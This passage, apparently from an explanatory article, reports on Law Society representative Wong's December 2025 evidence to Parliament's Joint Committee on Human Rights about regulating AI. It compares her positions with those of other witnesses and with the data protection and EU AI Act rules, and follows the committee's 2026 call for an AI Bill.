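Wong worked on non-binding guidance for public bodies at the Alan Turing Institute. She joined the Law Society in 2023 and has worked there on guidance for solicitors, who can face court sanctions if they misuse AI. The Law Society lobbies for solicitors, while a separate body, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, regulates them. On 17 December 2025, Wong gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on behalf of the Law Society, so she presented its positions, which may differ from her own.

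### Advice to solicitors on AI

The Law Society's *Artificial intelligence (AI) strategy*, published in September 2024, aims for AI to benefit both firms and clients, for the legal sector to influence how governments regulate AI, and for solicitors to use it in ways that support the rule of law and access to justice. The strategy names no author, so Wong's part in it is unclear. However, *AI in legal practice*, the Law Society of Ireland's announcement for a webinar at which she spoke, includes the guidance on generative AI in the work she leads.

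The guidance is mainly for small and medium-sized firms. The Law Society advises them to decide what a tool is for, find out whether the supplier will train its models on their data, and check every output. It updated the guidance in September 2025 after a High Court judgment on two cases in which court papers cited rulings that did not exist. Solicitors remain responsible for what they file, even if a colleague or a computer drafted it. The court warned that a public reprimand would rarely be enough punishment and that the most serious cases could go to the police.

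This puts most of the risk on the firm. The Law Society points out that developers have no statutory duty to check that their tools' outputs are accurate, and tells firms to negotiate warranties and limits on liability with suppliers. A large City firm might manage that, but a three-solicitor high-street practice has little hope of changing an AI company's terms.

The Law Society published a longer practice note in October 2026. According to Rose's article about it, *Law Society* (2026), the note suggests treating AI output as sceptically as a trainee's work. Firms probably need a client's specific consent before using confidential information to train AI, and those that bill by the hour should not charge for time AI saved them.

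The same month, the Law Society published research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Hilborne (2026), in *Agentic AI could become “default doorway” into justice system*, reports that the researchers predicted agents could become most people's way into the justice system by spotting legal problems, explaining rights and pursuing claims. They warned that technology companies could then influence which rights people learn about and use. The researchers interviewed 30 people, and the 19 who worked at the leading edge of legal AI may expect more of it than most lawyers do. The warning is still plausible, because a company that sells legal help has commercial reasons to steer people towards some options.

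### Three choices for Parliament

Lord Alton of Liverpool, who chaired the December hearing, asked Wong whether existing law was adequate and whether Parliament needed to pass new legislation. She described three choices that any government would face.

One conflict is over how much to regulate. Too little regulation could leave justice and human rights without safeguards, while too much could discourage innovation and make the UK "a taker as opposed to a maker" of technology. But the Law Society's other statements suggest this conflict is often weaker than it sounds. Later in the hearing, Wong said regulation could encourage firms to adopt technology early by giving them legal certainty. The Law Society took the same position in January 2026 on the government's proposed AI Growth Lab, a scheme for testing AI under supervision. It argued that existing professional rules did not hold back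 AI and that firms needed "clarity, not deregulation", according to its *AI and lawtech*.

Another choice is whether to regulate AI separately in each sector or set common rules for all of them. Wong said that sector-specific rules could draw on professional expertise. A legal regulator, for example, understands client confidentiality, which a general AI regulator might not. But separate rules also risk fragmenting protection. Ellen Lefley, a senior lawyer at the law reform charity JUSTICE, told the committee that the 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales can each write their own policy on live facial recognition, with different standards of accuracy and no central place to test the software on police data. Lefley favoured keeping the sector regulators but adding an authority to look for gaps between them. Lord Holmes of Richmond had proposed this in a Private Members' Bill, which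 is introduced by an individual member of Parliament rather than the government.

Parliament would also have to define AI. Wong warned that an overly technical definition could make the rules less effective, while a very broad one would cover older machine learning and low-risk tools. Her 2019 study of data portability had called for more technical detail in the law, because organisations could not tell which file formats complied. The two positions are compatible, since file formats change more slowly than AI does. Data protection law avoids part of the definition problem because its rules on automated decisions depend on how much a decision affects someone and whether a human was meaningfully involved. They therefore apply to a simple scoring formula as well as to a large language model.

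On all three choices, Wong described the options more than she chose between them. The Law Society preferred an approach based on risk and principles. A risk-based approach puts stricter rules on a tool that helps decide who goes to prison than on one that schedules meetings. The principles included fairness, accountability and explainability, and assessments would measure whether systems met them. These principles overlap with SAFE-D, the framework from Wong's previous workplace.

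Louise Hooper, a barrister at Garden Court Chambers, objected that regulating by risk means "regulating backwards", because lawmakers wait for a technology to cause harm before they classify it as risky. She thought starting from people's rights might work better. Her objection is a fair criticism of a fixed list of risky technologies, but less so of a system that assesses each new use before deployment.

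In December 2025, Wong did not directly answer Lord Alton's question about new legislation and spoke only of what should happen if the UK regulated further. The Law Society had been clearer in June 2023, shortly before she joined, when it responded to a government white paper on AI. It wanted flexible principles combined with firm legislation, including definitions of high-risk contexts and dangerous capabilities, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Legal sector must play an integral role*.

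### Why telling people is not enough

Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws asked whether data protection law did enough to ensure people knew when organisations used AI. Hooper said no. Wong replied that "just informing is insufficient", because data protection law alone could not prevent unethical uses of AI, and people might not know that anyone was using it on them.

She had given another reason earlier in the hearing, which was that a system's decisions can look fair individually and still show a pattern of unfairness across a group. A rejected applicant who learns that an algorithm was involved cannot see how it treated everyone else, so someone with access to all the results has to check.

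Lefley's evidence on facial recognition shows why people need both information and protection. She told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Home Office had just released test results for software that police had used for over a year to search for faces in recorded images. By her account, the software was 100 times more inaccurate for Black women than for white women. Police did not have to tell suspects they had used it, so someone wrongly matched might never know to complain. Telling suspects would not have made the software more accurate, however, and they would still have needed the test results and an affordable way to challenge the police.

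### A job application before and after the 2025 Act

Wong also told the committee that, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations no longer needed individual consent for automated decision-making and could rely on their legitimate interests as the lawful basis. This is broadly right for most personal data, but it leaves out some of the protection that remains.

Suppose a supermarket uses software to score job applications and automatically reject the lowest-scoring ones, without a recruiter looking at them. Losing the chance of a job is serious enough for the rules to apply.

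Under the old Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the supermarket could do this only if the applicant gave explicit consent, a law authorised it, or the decision was necessary for a contract with her. Consent would have been doubtful, since she might fear being rejected if she refused. The supermarket could have argued that it had too many applications for people to read, but it would have had to show that no less intrusive method was practical. A cautious employer would have asked a recruiter to review the rejections.

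The Act replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, seven weeks after the hearing. The supermarket can now let the software reject her without her consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so and her own interests do not outweigh it. The supermarket must tell her about the decision and let her make her case, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result.

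Consent had therefore never been the only way to justify an automated decision, although the Act made doing so much easier. Under the Act, the applicant can still demand that a person intervene, so the protection goes beyond the "simply informing" that Wong's evidence might suggest.

The old restrictions also largely still apply to special category data. If the software used information about the applicant's health, the supermarket would need her explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contractual or legal reason for the decision. It also could not rely on the seventh lawful basis that the Act added for an automated decision. Hooper warned that the stricter rules may not apply to ordinary data that stands in for protected characteristics, as a postcode sometimes does for ethnicity.

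Wong's underlying concern is still justified. Before the Act, the supermarket usually needed a special reason to automate the decision. Now the applicant has to object after the software has rejected her, which is a clear case of responsibilisation. Few people will object over a job they may not get anyway.

The safeguards also do not apply if a human is meaningfully involved in the decision. A recruiter who approves 200 rejections in ten minutes is probably not meaningfully involved, but the Act does not set a minimum level of scrutiny. It lets ministers clarify what counts as meaningful involvement through regulations. In 2023, the Law Society had asked the government to define meaningful human intervention. Lefley added that when a human takes part, people have no equivalent right to be told about the AI's role.

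### The EU AI Act's moving timetable

Asked what the UK could learn from the EU AI Act, Wong praised it as one of the first attempts to identify the harms of AI and regulate them. She also said companies had complained that technical standards were missing and that the duty to train staff was too vague. The Act can apply to British organisations, for example when a London law firm uses AI to produce advice for a client's Paris office. Wong warned that if the UK allowed uses of AI that the EU had banned, it would depart from the EU's values on justice and human rights as well as its rules.

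Her list of banned uses included emotion recognition, though the Act bans this only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. She correctly said that the Act had come into force in August 2024. She also said that it would apply in stages until August 2026, but the last stage in the original Act was in August 2027. A month before the hearing, the European Commission had proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments. Wong mentioned the package but not the delay. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates.

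| Rules | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Apply |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

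A British company that took August 2026 as the final deadline would therefore have prepared for some of the strictest rules more than a year early. The delay also weakens the Act as a model for the UK, because nobody yet knows how well its rules for high-risk systems work.

### What the three witnesses asked for

At the end of the hearing, Lord Dholakia asked each witness for two recommendations. Lefley wanted every public body to publish records of its algorithmic tools under the existing transparency standard, and to tell people when it had used AI in a decision about them. She also wanted public bodies to assess a tool's impact on human rights before using it, as a bill from Lord Clement-Jones would require.

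Hooper recommended the Holmes and Clement-Jones bills together and told the committee to "be brave". She had agreed earlier that the government should introduce the legislation itself, and suggested combining the two bills into a framework that left the details to regulators. Holmes has continued to press for a law covering all sectors. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), he argues that a voluntary "wait and see" approach is no longer acceptable.

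Wong asked the government to make more use of solicitors' expertise in responsible AI and to keep leading international discussions on technology and human rights. Ministers could accept both recommendations without changing any law. Lefley and Hooper, by contrast, wanted duties that people could hold organisations to.

The difference probably partly reflects whom the witnesses represented. JUSTICE campaigns for people affected by the justice system, and Hooper could speak for herself. The Law Society represents lawyers who use AI, advise the companies that develop it and sometimes sue those companies, so it has reason to avoid taking sides. Its members have relevant expertise, but one would also expect their professional body to ask Parliament to prioritise them.

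The witnesses also disagreed about the benefits of AI in legal work. Wong said that it could speed up cases by searching through large bundles of documents. Hooper had found several clear errors in AI-assisted research for the hearing, and cited error rates of 17% to 30% for the best legal research software. Hooper wanted courts to try AI on commercial litigants first, because they have the money and power to complain if it fails. Her proposal does not depend on those error rates, which are a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026.

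### The committee calls for an AI Bill

The committee published its report on 14 September 2026. It concluded that existing law was too fragmented to protect people from harms caused by AI, and called for a dedicated AI Bill and a single independent regulator with legal powers. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) states that the report contains 20 formal recommendations and 39 conclusions.

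The committee agreed with the Law Society that regulation should depend on risk, but set out in much more detail what that would mean. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. Parliament would ban some uses outright, after a public consultation on the details. The committee's candidates for a ban include AI that infers people's emotions and very powerful systems that could escape human control. Wong had described the EU's bans approvingly, but had not asked for a British list of bans, prior approval or a new regulator.

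The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wanted developers to share responsibility for preventing harm, and criticised large technology companies' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Hooper and Lefley had both argued for spreading liability along the supply chain, but Wong did not address the subject at the hearing. Solicitors could benefit considerably from shared responsibility, because a small firm that cannot negotiate a warranty would be better protected if the law required the developer to check its system for risks.

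The committee's position on automated decisions was closer to Wong's. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for stronger UK GDPR rules and says that merely having a "human in the loop" is not meaningful involvement. In the supermarket example, such rules would stop the employer from avoiding the safeguards by having a recruiter click "approve".

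These conclusions show little sign of Wong's personal influence. The report's summary does not mention her or the Law Society. It quotes one witness, Lefley, though not by name, as saying that "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights." The committee held ten hearings and received over 70 written submissions, and many people besides Wong favour a risk-based approach. The Law Society's own account of the hearing, in its *Westminster update*, emphasises her call for a principled approach and reports no specific commitment from the committee.

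The government had promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but had not introduced a bill by the time of the report. The government's response was due by 14 November 2026. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, criticises the government for missing the deadline. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also reports that the deadline passed "with no commitments". The joint letter asks the Prime Minister for an AI Bill with binding duties, bans and an independent regulator. JUSTICE signed it, but the Law Society did not.
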